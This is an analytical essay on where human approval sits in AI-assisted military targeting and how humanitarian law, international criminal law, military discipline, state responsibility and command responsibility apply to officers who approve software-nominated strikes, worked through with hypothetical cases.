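# Where human approval must sit in AI-enabled targeting to preserve accountability

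## How a target becomes a strike, and where people approve it

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and checking the result. In a large armed force, intelligence analysts build a file on each possible target, planners pick weapons, lawyers advise and commanders decide. This sequence, from a commander's objectives to the strike and its assessment, is called the targeting chain. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in the chain to sift surveillance data, rank possible targets and propose attacks. They say that a human still approves every strike.

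An assurance that a human approves each strike does not specify which human, or what that person approves. A general who signs a list of forty targets and the pilot who releases the bomb have both approved a strike, but they have different information and can refuse different things.

### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides American targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) follows the same pattern. A hypothetical fuel depot near an enemy port shows how the phases work.

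In phase 1 the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance gives priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and names anyone to whom the commander delegates later approvals. The commander has therefore settled who may approve the depot as a target before anyone has looked at it.

Phase 2 is target development. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply, identify the depot as a part whose loss would matter, and open an electronic folder on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the depot joins a list of candidates. A target validation authority, who is the commander or a delegate, then adds the depot to a target list, sends the folder back for more work, or proposes the depot for the no-strike list of protected places. A listed target may carry restrictions, such as a ban on one type of munition.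 Subordinate commanders then put forward the listed targets they want struck in the coming period, and the staff merge these into one draft list, ranked by priority.

In phase 3, planners work out which weapons would be effective against the target. Trained staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm. This estimate mainly affects who must approve the strike. If the expected harm passes a threshold set for the region, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that casualty figures must not be the only basis for deciding whether to strike.

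In phase 4, the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list. In the Marine version, this happens at a meeting called the targeting coordination board. Under the manual's sample agenda, the decision-maker validates new targets, approves the priority list, approves individual strike packages, rules on repeat attacks and considers changes to the authorities, in one sitting. "The commander approved it" can therefore refer to any of several different decisions.

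In phase 5, execution, units receive their orders, plan the mission and carry it out. Before they strike, they check that the depot still matters to the plan, that its location is accurate and that they have identified it correctly. These checks can lead to the strike being changed or cancelled, even though it was approved in phase 4.

Phase 6 is assessment. Analysts estimate the damage to the depot and any harm to civilians, and the staff recommend whether to attack again. That recommendation goes back to the commander or a delegate.

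Validating a target and ordering an attack on it are separate powers. The power to order a strike is called target engagement authority, and a commander can delegate it to subordinate commanders. The U.S. Marine Corps allows one person to hold the validation authority and another the engagement authority. The depot may stay on a list of valid targets for weeks without anyone having permission to bomb it.

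### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The depot is an example of deliberate targeting, which the Marine manual describes as looking days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting looks hours ahead and deals with targets that people found too late or did not select in time to include in that plan. If the target is a moving vehicle, the last decision-maker may have far less time.

Dynamic targeting has six steps of its own: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the first three, sensors detect something, and operators establish what and where it is and keep watching it. Most of the approvals come in the fourth step, "target", when staff validate the target, check it against the rules and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain a decision to engage. This step compresses the work of phases 2 to 4 of the deliberate process.

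The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept that the file on a dynamic target may be less complete. They also note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out every step from detection to attack by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval. The Marine manual permits commanders to delegate engagement authority to officers on the scene, but warns that this often carries a relatively high risk.

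The two categories also overlap. Staff plan the attack on an "on-call" target in advance but strike it only once someone locates it. One officer may approve the plan on Monday and another trigger the strike on Thursday, based on facts the first officer never saw.

### Vetting and validation

Vetting means checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, such as whether a site really is a fuel depot. Validation means checking whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement. International humanitarian law governs the conduct of war, and military manuals usually call it the law of war or the law of armed conflict. The rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force.

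The difference matters because a validator can reason well from an inaccurate folder. Suppose the depot closed two years ago and a clinic now uses the building. If the folder still describes a depot, the military and legal cases will both look sound, since both start from the folder.

Vetting is optional under the doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to examine targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity, or that may have civilian as well as military uses. The Joint Chiefs reasonably advise against vetting everything, because the volume would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers are non-binding advice whose purpose is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", so the commander remains responsible for the decision.

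The 2018 text is not wholly consistent, since it later describes validation as a check on "vetted candidate targets", as if vetting had always happened. The Marine manual is clearer. The validation authority may require vetting by the intelligence agencies, but no general rule requires it. Vetting can also be quick. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on target development, set a timeframe for an "expedited" version. A target that skips agency vetting has still passed its own command's quality checks, but nobody outside that command has reviewed it.

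### Where software enters the chain

Public debate often treats two kinds of military AI as one. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide, and does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* and find that they are used at different stages of the targeting process.

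Autonomous weapons belong to execution, phase 5 of the American cycle, but decision-support software can be used in much more of the cycle. In target development, it can produce nominations, which are proposals to attack a particular person or object. It can do this by looking for people whose daily behaviour correlates with that of existing suspects, for example. In phase 3, it can suggest a munition or help to estimate civilian harm. During execution it can track a target's location, and afterwards it can help to assess damage. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that using such software to set objectives in phase 1 was still more aspiration than practice. The best-known systems that armies have used in targeting include the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) discusses all three.

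Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Much of the argument that decision support is safer depends on that person. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations turns the software into an autonomous weapon in practice.

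Hardware and settings can also blur the line. The American Patriot air-defence missile system can fall into either category, depending on its mode. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that has already been detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Some experimental programmes also connect decision-support software directly to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon for its user.

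### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Officials often describe human control as "in the loop," meaning the machine cannot proceed until a human acts, or "on the loop," meaning the machine proceeds by itself while a human watches and can intervene. A Patriot crew is in the loop in manual mode, and on the loop in auto-fire mode if it supervises and can halt the engagement.

Both phrases describe when a person can affect a machine, but not which decision that person makes. The Patriot operator in manual mode decides whether to fire, but only after the target has been selected. An analyst who accepts a software nomination is also in the loop, but acts weeks before an attack and has no power to order one. A commander who approves a list without opening the folders is in the loop too. A military could truthfully report a human in the loop in all three cases, and an investigator would still not know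 whether anyone had checked that the target was a depot.

It is more useful to ask what each person approved. Five approvals bear on a strike in which software plays a part:

1. The system: someone decides that the armed force may use the software, and for which tasks.
2. The rules: political leaders and commanders set the rules of engagement and decide who holds target engagement authority.
3. The target file: someone accepts the intelligence on a target and validates it.
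4. The nomination: someone accepts a proposal, from a person or from software, to attack this person or object.
5. The release: someone orders the attack or fires the weapon, and someone may still be able to stop it.

The order is approximate. Software can nominate a person before analysts have built a full file, and in dynamic targeting one officer may handle the file, the nomination and the release together.

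### Four kinds of accountability

Someone who is accountable for a strike can be made to answer for it, but to whom, and with what consequence, varies.

Criminal accountability means that a court can convict an individual. The prosecution must normally prove what the accused intended, knew or disregarded, which is called the mental element. Under command responsibility, commanders can also be held liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Disciplinary accountability means that the armed force can itself reprimand, demote or dismiss someone who broke an order or neglected a duty, whether or not a crime took place. State accountability means that the country is responsible under international law for what its forces do, and may owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. Moral accountability means that someone deserves blame, whether or not a tribunal judges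 them.

One form of accountability can easily apply without another. An officer who skims a file and approves a strike on a clinic may deserve blame and lose a command, even if a prosecutor cannot show that the officer knew or suspected the building was a clinic. The state may also owe compensation.

Blanchard and Bruun report that states agree that legal responsibility rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. An investigator must still determine which human is responsible. This is difficult because it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system produced a given output, and because the result may reflect choices by many people, from designers to operators, none of whom made the whole decision.

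### What makes an approval substantive

A signature alone does not show that the approver exercised judgement. Four conditions give a workable test. The approver must have the authority to refuse, independent information about the target (evidence other than the output under review), and enough time and competence to weigh that evidence. The approver must also record a reason. An approval is substantive if it meets all four conditions and nominal if it lacks any of them, however senior the approver.

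Assaad and Dorsey, arguing from law and systems engineering, reach several of the same requirements. They want safeguards that keep people free to question or override a recommendation even under time pressure, training in both the technology and the operator's legal accountability, and systems that others can audit. Independent information matters because decision-support software filters what its user sees of the battlefield, and a user who sees only the filtered picture has little chance of noticing what the filter got wrong.

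Suppose that software nominates a warehouse as a rocket store, and one officer gives the nomination substantive approval. The officer, who is free to reject the nomination, opens that morning's drone footage and a separate report from a source on the ground. The officer has trained on the software and knows that it tends to confuse farm machinery with launchers. After half an hour, the officer approves and writes that the footage shows crews loading rockets and that no civilians have entered since dawn.

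A second officer, with the same rank and power to refuse, receives the same nomination as one of thirty due within the hour. The screen shows a confidence score and a summary written by the software. The officer clicks "approve", and the log records a name and a time. This approval is nominal, even if the warehouse turns out to hold rockets. The first officer could still be wrong, if the source lied or the footage was misleading, but an investigator could find out what that officer believed and why, and judge whether the belief was reasonable.

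## What the law asks of the person who approves an attack

An officer who approves a strike on the wrong target may have violated several bodies of law, or none. International humanitarian law requires attackers to take care before they strike. International criminal law punishes a much narrower range of conduct, most of it deliberate. Military law can punish mere neglect of duty. The result under each depends on what the officer knew and what they did to find out.

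### Whom the duties bind

The central text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 places its main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 American strike in Iran, treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

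An officer who orders the release of a weapon clearly decides upon an attack. A commander who approves a ranked list of targets plans an attack, and on a natural reading, so does an officer who accepts a target that software nominated for the list. An official who bought the software two years earlier probably neither plans nor decides upon an attack, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary.

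A speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo said that the duty to take precautions falls on people who have both the authority and the practical capability to take them (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only from a given level of command upwards, but the speaker saw no reason to read that limit into the text.

When software sets the pace, an officer who must rule on thirty nominations an hour has the authority to check each one but lacks the practical capability to do so. That should not excuse everyone. Whoever set the rate could have set a lower one, and if that person also planned the attacks, the duty to take precautions applies to them too.

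Planners rarely see a target for themselves. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, accepted that planners may rely on information from intelligence services, but argued that the chain from intelligence service to planner has "as many levels of liability as there are links". The intelligence service is liable for unreliable information. The planner is liable for a wrong decision made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith, even if the intelligence was sound.

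### Verifying the target

Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building that met this definition five years ago may not meet it now. Quéguiner adds that the attacker must update the information if time passes between the decision and the strike.

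The duty concerns conduct rather than results. Quéguiner writes that an armed force need not own the most advanced sensors but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. A commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. What is feasible depends on time and resources, so a fixed building requires more checking than a rocket launcher that has just appeared. Even hurried procedures must allow for real precautions. Quéguiner cites reports from the 2003 Iraq war that American assessments of civilian harm usually worked for pre-planned targets but often failed for targets that emerged suddenly.

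If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to presume that they are. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

Almost every wartime decision involves some doubt, so courts must decide how much is acceptable. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, addressed this in *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, its judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. They set no percentage. A software confidence score of 85 per cent does not settle the legal question, because the officer still needs a reasonable belief about the particular person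 or house.

Suspicion alone is not enough. Quéguiner criticises American attacks in 2003 on buildings thought to contain Iraqi leaders. The attackers relied partly on intercepted satellite phones, but finding a phone does not necessarily mean finding its owner. Software that nominates people as targets by tracking their phones has the same weakness unless someone checks who is carrying them.

Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* argues that when software generates a finished target profile, the person who authorises it lacks the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful. Villar does not see this problem in systems that only display information. The objection is sound when the officer sees only the profile, but weaker when the officer also has independent information and time to weigh it. Article 57 requires the officer to verify the target, but does not forbid starting from a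 machine's suggestion.

### Weighing civilian harm

Even a military target may be unlawful to attack. The rule of proportionality requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain if it may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A collateral damage estimate covers only the expected harm, not the military advantage it must be weighed against. Two expected civilian deaths may be excessive if the target is a broken truck, while a higher number may be lawful if the target is a headquarters directing an offensive.

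Because the law uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", a court judges the decision to attack as of the moment it was made. The Galić judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's summary of the case, describes one shelling in which half the victims were soldiers. The judges still found that the attack, when planned, was clearly expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

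An inaccurate target file also distorts this calculation, because an officer who believes a house is an empty command post will expect few civilian deaths.

### When a breach becomes a crime

A person who breaches Article 57 has not necessarily committed a war crime. The *Rome Statute*, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains no separate offence of failing to verify a target. For wars between states, its Article 8 makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, or to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Protocol's rule on proportionality contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", so the crime is narrower than the rule.

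The list of offences is shorter for wars against armed groups. It includes intentional attacks on civilians, but it has no general offence of attacking civilian objects and no offence of disproportionate attack.

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who approves an attack can be guilty of a crime without firing a weapon, because the article also covers committing a crime through someone else, ordering it, or assisting it. An officer who knowingly orders a strike on civilians is clearly covered. An analyst who forwards a false target nomination is a harder case, because assistance counts only if it is given for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

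Article 30 makes intent and knowledge the default mental element. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a fact if they are aware that it exists. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the required mental element, and the text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who sincerely but unreasonably mistakes a family for fighters has a defence under this wording, although a court may doubt the officer's sincerity.

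The ICTY set a lower threshold. Galić commanded the corps that besieged Sarajevo, and the trial judges sentenced him to twenty years in prison for a campaign of sniping and shelling. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the judges held that this word covers recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless person accepts that a result is possible without being certain of it. The tribunal's appeal judges took the same view in a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, a legal information service on international crimes.

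The Galić judgment is less clear about what the attacker must know about the victims. At one point the judges required proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of their civilian status, but "should have been aware" is ordinarily the language of negligence, which the judges had just excluded. The ICTY's own summary drops the phrase and requires actual awareness. Under both versions, if the victim's status is in doubt, the prosecution must prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim to be a combatant.

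Whether recklessness is enough outside the ICTY is disputed. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions the claim that recklessness has become the customary standard, because that claim typically rests on decisions of international tribunals, while states keep the primary responsibility for trying wartime offences. At the ICC, Article 30 is the obstacle to relying on recklessness. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that crimes of this kind require direct intent.

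National military law can set an even lower threshold of fault. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the criminal code of the American armed forces, makes dereliction of duty an offence. According to Just Security, the prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It need not prove any intention to hit a civilian. This makes Article 92 the most realistic criminal charge for a careless approval. However, it applies to uniformed service members, so it would not normally cover a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency. The prosecution must also link the failure to a specific person with a specific duty.

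### One wrong approval, four states of mind

Suppose a US Army major holds target engagement authority during a war between two states. Software nominates a house as an enemy command post because dozens of phones used by soldiers have connected from it. The major approves the strike, which kills nine people. The house belonged to a family who repaired phones. The table gives the likely result for four versions of the major, assuming each body of law applies.

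| The major | Humanitarian law | Rome Statute | ICTY standard | UCMJ Article 92 | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a family home | Breach | War crime | War crime | Wilful dereliction, with graver charges available | Responsible |
| Suspected it | Breach | Probably no crime | Probably a war crime | Dereliction | Responsible |
| Was careless | Breach | No crime | Probably no crime | Negligent dereliction | Responsible |
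| Was misled without fault | No breach of Article 57 | No crime | No crime | No offence | Disputed |

In the first version, an analyst has shown the major footage of the family and the repair shop. The major believes it but approves the attack anyway, so this is an intentional attack on civilians. The software's error is irrelevant because the major no longer relied on it.

The second major has only a warning that the phones might belong to customers. The major thinks this quite possible but approves the attack without asking for the footage. Doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status and the duty to seek more information, so the approval breaches humanitarian law. But Article 30 requires awareness that a family lives there, and the major only thinks one may. The ICTY standard fits better, because the major accepted a known risk. Even under that standard, the prosecution would have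 to show that nobody could reasonably have believed the occupants to be fighters, and a strong nomination might help the defence.

The careless major never thinks about customers. The file contains a photograph of the shop sign, but the major does not open the file. Checking was feasible, so failing to check breaches Article 57, but the major did not consciously take a risk. Article 92 applies if the major's duties included reviewing the file. If local procedure required only a glance at the software's summary, the defence will argue that the major did what the job required.

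In the last version, the major opens the file, watches the footage and consults a second source, but the enemy has removed the shop sign and the source is lying. The major has done everything feasible, and the strike kills nine civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether it still breaches the separate rule against attacking civilian objects. Just Security describes that rule as objective, meaning the target must actually be a military objective. It notes that the United States treats a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. On the American view, nobody has broken the law in this case.

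In both the second and third versions, the major clicked "approve" without opening the footage, but only one of the two was worried. That difference is easy to describe but hard to prove in court, and it may be impossible to prove if the log records only a name and a time. The Rome Statute also gives an officer little reason to look closely, since someone who never opens the file never acquires the guilty knowledge. Article 92 does give an officer a reason to look, because failing to look can be the offence.

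### Why most honest errors leave no criminal

International criminal lawyers mostly accept this outcome for real accidents. According to Bo, Kevin Jon Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine but mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank. Heller regards this as a non-criminal accident and argues that autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen the gap in accountability that human error already leaves. The rule is reasonable because commanders have to act on incomplete information, and imprisoning them for every wrong guess would punish people who had acted as well as anyone could.

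But "honest error" also covers many mistakes that somebody could have prevented. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how each participant in a fatal strike can blame another. The person who estimated casualties may feel that the commander pushed for a low number, while the commander may feel entitled to trust the estimate. If nine people die because of several small failures, no single failure may look serious enough to prosecute. Bo adds that states have often lacked the political will to pursue cases of unintended harm, and that few criminal cases concern the conduct of hostilities.

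A broader criminal offence would cover more of these failures, but a conviction would still require one person whose failure was serious enough. Prosecutors might also charge the junior officer whose name is in the log and not the people who built a process that depended on that officer rushing.

### What the state owes

Quéguiner treats the duties of precaution as binding standards, and a state that breaches them bears international responsibility even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation "if the case demands". A lawyer can show that the United States failed to verify the house without proving what the careless major was thinking. States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, even unconfirmed ones, according to Just Security.

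In practice this is a weak remedy for the family's relatives. Governments normally bring such claims against each other, and the relatives' own government may not want to bring one or may trade it away in a peace settlement. The remedy also requires a breach, so the state owes nothing if the major was misled without fault and a court accepts the American reading of the law.

In *War Torts* (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a way to fill that gap. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation. Under her proposal, states would pay for civilian harm caused by their military operations, whether or not the operations were lawful. The relatives would not have to prove what the major knew. Having to pay would also give the state a financial reason to improve its software and checking procedures. Criminal law would still apply to deliberate attacks.

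Critics can fairly object that war torts may let states, especially rich ones, buy permission to kill civilians. That objection seems weaker than it first appears, because states now pay nothing for lawful harm. Causation would often be hard to prove in a city that several armed forces have shelled, and careful armies that record the harm they do would give claimants evidence that secretive armies would not. The greatest obstacle is consent, since the states that carry out most air strikes would be agreeing to pay most of the compensation. War torts would also do little for individual accountability, because a government could pay a victim's family without establishing who approved the strike or why.

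### Does opaque software widen the gap?

Several writers argue that AI makes matters much worse because nobody can explain its outputs. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* makes the strongest claim, that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing and is merely "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), Khyati Singh likewise describes an "accountability void" and argues that operators cannot validate a target if they cannot explain why the software chose it.

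This overstates the effect on the duty to verify. Article 57 requires checking the target, and an officer can learn that a house is a repair shop without knowing how the software weighed the phone data. Commanders have long relied on informants whose reasoning they could not fully inspect. Decision-support software also avoids a problem that autonomous weapons raise. Bo reports a debate over whether an attack caused by an autonomous system's failure counts as its user's act, but a major who orders a strike on a target the software nominated has clearly acted.

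Opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving the mental element. A human analyst might say "I'm not sure about this one", and an officer who heard that and went ahead would look reckless. Software that gives only a high score gives no such warning, so an officer who would once have been suspicious no longer is, and belongs in the third or fourth row of the table instead of the second. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, supports this reasoning. It argues that even if courts accepted a lesser form of intent, such as knowingly accepting a risk, most cases of human-machine teaming might still not meet that standard, because autonomy changes what the people involved can know.

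Testing could partly reverse this. Suppose trials show that one nomination in ten is wrong, and the major has read the results. The major may reasonably think that any single nomination is probably right, but knows that approving it unchecked carries a substantial risk. That makes recklessness easier to prove than it would be with an informant whose error rate nobody had measured. Over a thousand unchecked approvals, the major can be almost certain that some of the attacks will hit the wrong people. It is unclear whether a court would treat that near-certainty as awareness under Article 30 or insist on looking at each attack separately. Bo found in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

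Decision-support software also makes it harder to trace an error to one person because, as Blanchard and Bruun note, an untraceable output can enter the targeting chain long before anyone considers a strike. They think the effect on accountability needs more study, and their caution is justified while the evidence is mainly legal argument.

The opposite danger is that investigators blame the wrong person. Bo points to studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over more of the flying, but responsibility stayed with the pilot. An armed force could treat its approving officers the same way. The major is easy to identify and has signed the log, while the people who configured the software, hid the uncertainty or set the pace may not appear in the strike's records.

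## When commanders answer for others: command responsibility and AI

The major who signed the log has superiors, and one of them may have set the pace of thirty nominations an hour or ignored reports that the software was unreliable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, such people can be liable for their subordinates' crimes even if they neither ordered the crimes nor took part in them. (A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly liable, so a prosecutor does not need this doctrine.)

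Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, lists three elements every version of the doctrine shares. There must be a superior-subordinate relationship. The superior must have known of the crimes, or been in a position the law treats as equivalent to knowing. The superior must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against them.

Courts developed these elements in cases about massacres, prison camps and marauding troops, where subordinates had clearly committed crimes. After a mistaken air strike, it is often unclear whether any subordinate committed a crime.

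### Effective control

Čelebići was a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and abused detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić, who ran it, argued that no document had appointed him. The appeal judges of the ICTY rejected this defence in 2001 because Mucić controlled the guards, arranged transfers and had the authority to release prisoners. They held that a superior is someone with effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. A formal title creates a presumption of control, which evidence can rebut.

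A colonel who can remove the major from the targeting cell, or send the major's case to a military prosecutor, passes this test easily. The engineer who wrote the ranking software may have shaped the major's decision more than the colonel did, but cannot give the major orders. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) points out that international courts do not treat even strong influence as effective control.

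### What a commander must have known

In 1945 an American military commission tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita for mass killings and rapes by Japanese troops in the Philippines. The commission held that a commander may be criminally liable if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. But it called it "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier commits a murder. Yamashita was hanged the next year. The ICTY judges later read the case as one about notice. The atrocities had gone on for almost eleven months, which gave him enough reason to investigate.

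The US Army's 1956 field manual also covered commanders who "should have had knowledge" through reports or other means. An American military judge took a narrower view in 1971, at the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The judge instructed the jury that Medina was guilty only if he actually knew that his men were killing civilians, or were about to, and wrongfully failed to act. The jury acquitted him.

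The ICTY's statute used the words "knew or had reason to know". In the Čelebići appeal, prosecutors argued that these words should cover a commander who lacks information because of a serious failure to seek it. The judges disagreed, requiring that the commander had information available that gave notice of possible crimes. The information could be quite general, such as a report that some soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission, and the commander need not have read it. In a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces, later judges at the tribunals asked whether the information was "sufficiently alarming" to give notice of the risk of similar crimes. An essay published by Global Policy Forum stresses that the ICTY's judgments had been inconsistent on the standard.

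Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets two tests of a superior's knowledge of subordinates' crimes. Paragraph (a), which the law report *Prosecutor v. Bemba* quotes, applies to military commanders and people effectively acting as such. They are liable if they knew of the crimes or, owing to the circumstances at the time, "should have known". Paragraph (b) applies to other superiors, such as the civilian head of an intelligence agency. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* calls this a higher standard for civilians, meaning that they are harder to convict.

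Some commentary confuses the two tests. For example, CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, a page in a legal database at the University of Nottingham, puts paragraph (b) under a heading marked "military".

The table compares the standards. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which subordinates committed war crimes, their commander left unread a report warning of those crimes, and the prosecution can prove everything else.

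| Standard | What is enough, short of actual knowledge | The commander with the unread report |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita (1945) | Widespread crimes and no effective attempt to discover and control them | Liable if the crimes were widespread |
| Medina instruction (1971) | Nothing | Not liable |
| ICTY, "had reason to know" | Available information that gives notice | Liable |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a), military | Circumstances in which the commander should have known | Liable, perhaps even if no report existed |
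| Rome Statute, Article 28(b), other superiors | Conscious disregard of information clearly indicating the crimes | Probably not liable, unless the superior avoided the report on purpose |

The "perhaps" in the fourth row marks an open question. In 2009 an ICC pre-trial chamber read "should have known" as requiring commanders to actively find out what their troops are doing, whether or not any information has reached them. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that Article 28(a) punishes negligence, but they note that the judges who later tried the same case did not address the point.

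Leaving a report unopened does not help a commander's defence under the ICTY test or Article 28(a), but it can help an officer charged under the Rome Statute with directly attacking civilians.

### How much a commander must do

A commander who learns of crimes can avoid liability by doing enough about them. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement whose troops committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. ICC trial judges convicted him in 2016 as the troops' commander, but the ICC (2018) acquitted him on appeal by three votes to two.

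The majority held that commanders need not take every conceivable measure. Commanders may weigh a measure's benefits and drawbacks, including its effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive one they can reasonably expect to work. Trial judges must identify what a reasonably diligent commander would have done at the time, rather than list possible measures in hindsight. The majority also thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators depended partly on the local authorities.

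An expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that the majority "placed the bar quite low" when Article 28 requires "all" necessary and reasonable measures. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could use distance to avoid their duties.

Remoteness should rarely succeed as a defence where targeting software is concerned. Bemba's difficulty was investigating on another state's territory, whereas the colonel in charge of a targeting cell, who may be thousands of kilometres from the strike, can lower the hourly quota, insist on recent footage for every nomination or switch the software off without leaving headquarters.

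Cost-benefit reasoning would help the colonel more, because judges who follow the Bemba majority would have to consider that slower approvals let some real targets escape. An honest but poor audit of the software might also be enough. The majority held that a commander answers for an independent inquiry's failings only if they were serious and the commander knew of them, could have corrected them and had the authority to do so.

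### Can software be a subordinate?

Some lawyers would apply the doctrine to the relationship between a commander and a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias apply it to autonomous cyber weapons, which choose and attack targets on computer networks. A commander can give such a weapon orders, restrict it to certain networks, monitor it and withdraw it, so they argue that it works within a system of command and control, much as a soldier does. They accept that control becomes doubtful if the weapon enters a closed network and can no longer communicate.

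Spadaro replies that commanders direct and withdraw every kind of weapon, yet only autonomous ones are called subordinates. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, which machines lack, and the threat of punishment can deter soldiers but not machines. Article 28 includes duties to repress crimes and to submit them to the authorities, but a commander cannot discipline software or refer it to a prosecutor. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that "repress" can also mean restrain, so a commander could meet that duty by patching a defect or taking the weapon out of service.

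Buchan and Tsagourias disagree most sharply with Spadaro about whether a machine's act can count as the crime for which a commander answers. They think the physical act is enough, relying on the view that a superior can still be liable if the subordinate has an excuse, such as a mental disorder. Spadaro objects that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. Her argument is better because an attack on civilians with no guilty mind behind it is not a war crime, so there is no crime to repress, even if patching the software may prevent further deaths.

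The dispute matters less for AI decision-support systems, because the colonel has an ordinary human subordinate, the major, whom a court can punish.

### When the subordinate has committed no crime

According to Spadaro, command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime, or was about to, with all its elements present, including the mental element. If the weapon's autonomy prevents its operator from forming the required intent, the operator's superior is not liable either.

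The same logic applies to the major who approved the strike on the phone repairers' house. Under the Rome Statute, approving it was clearly a war crime only if the major knew the house was a family home, so the colonel could be liable as a superior only in that case. Under the ICTY's recklessness standard, it would probably be enough that the major suspected the truth. If the major was merely careless, the colonel is not liable under command responsibility, however badly the colonel ran the cell.

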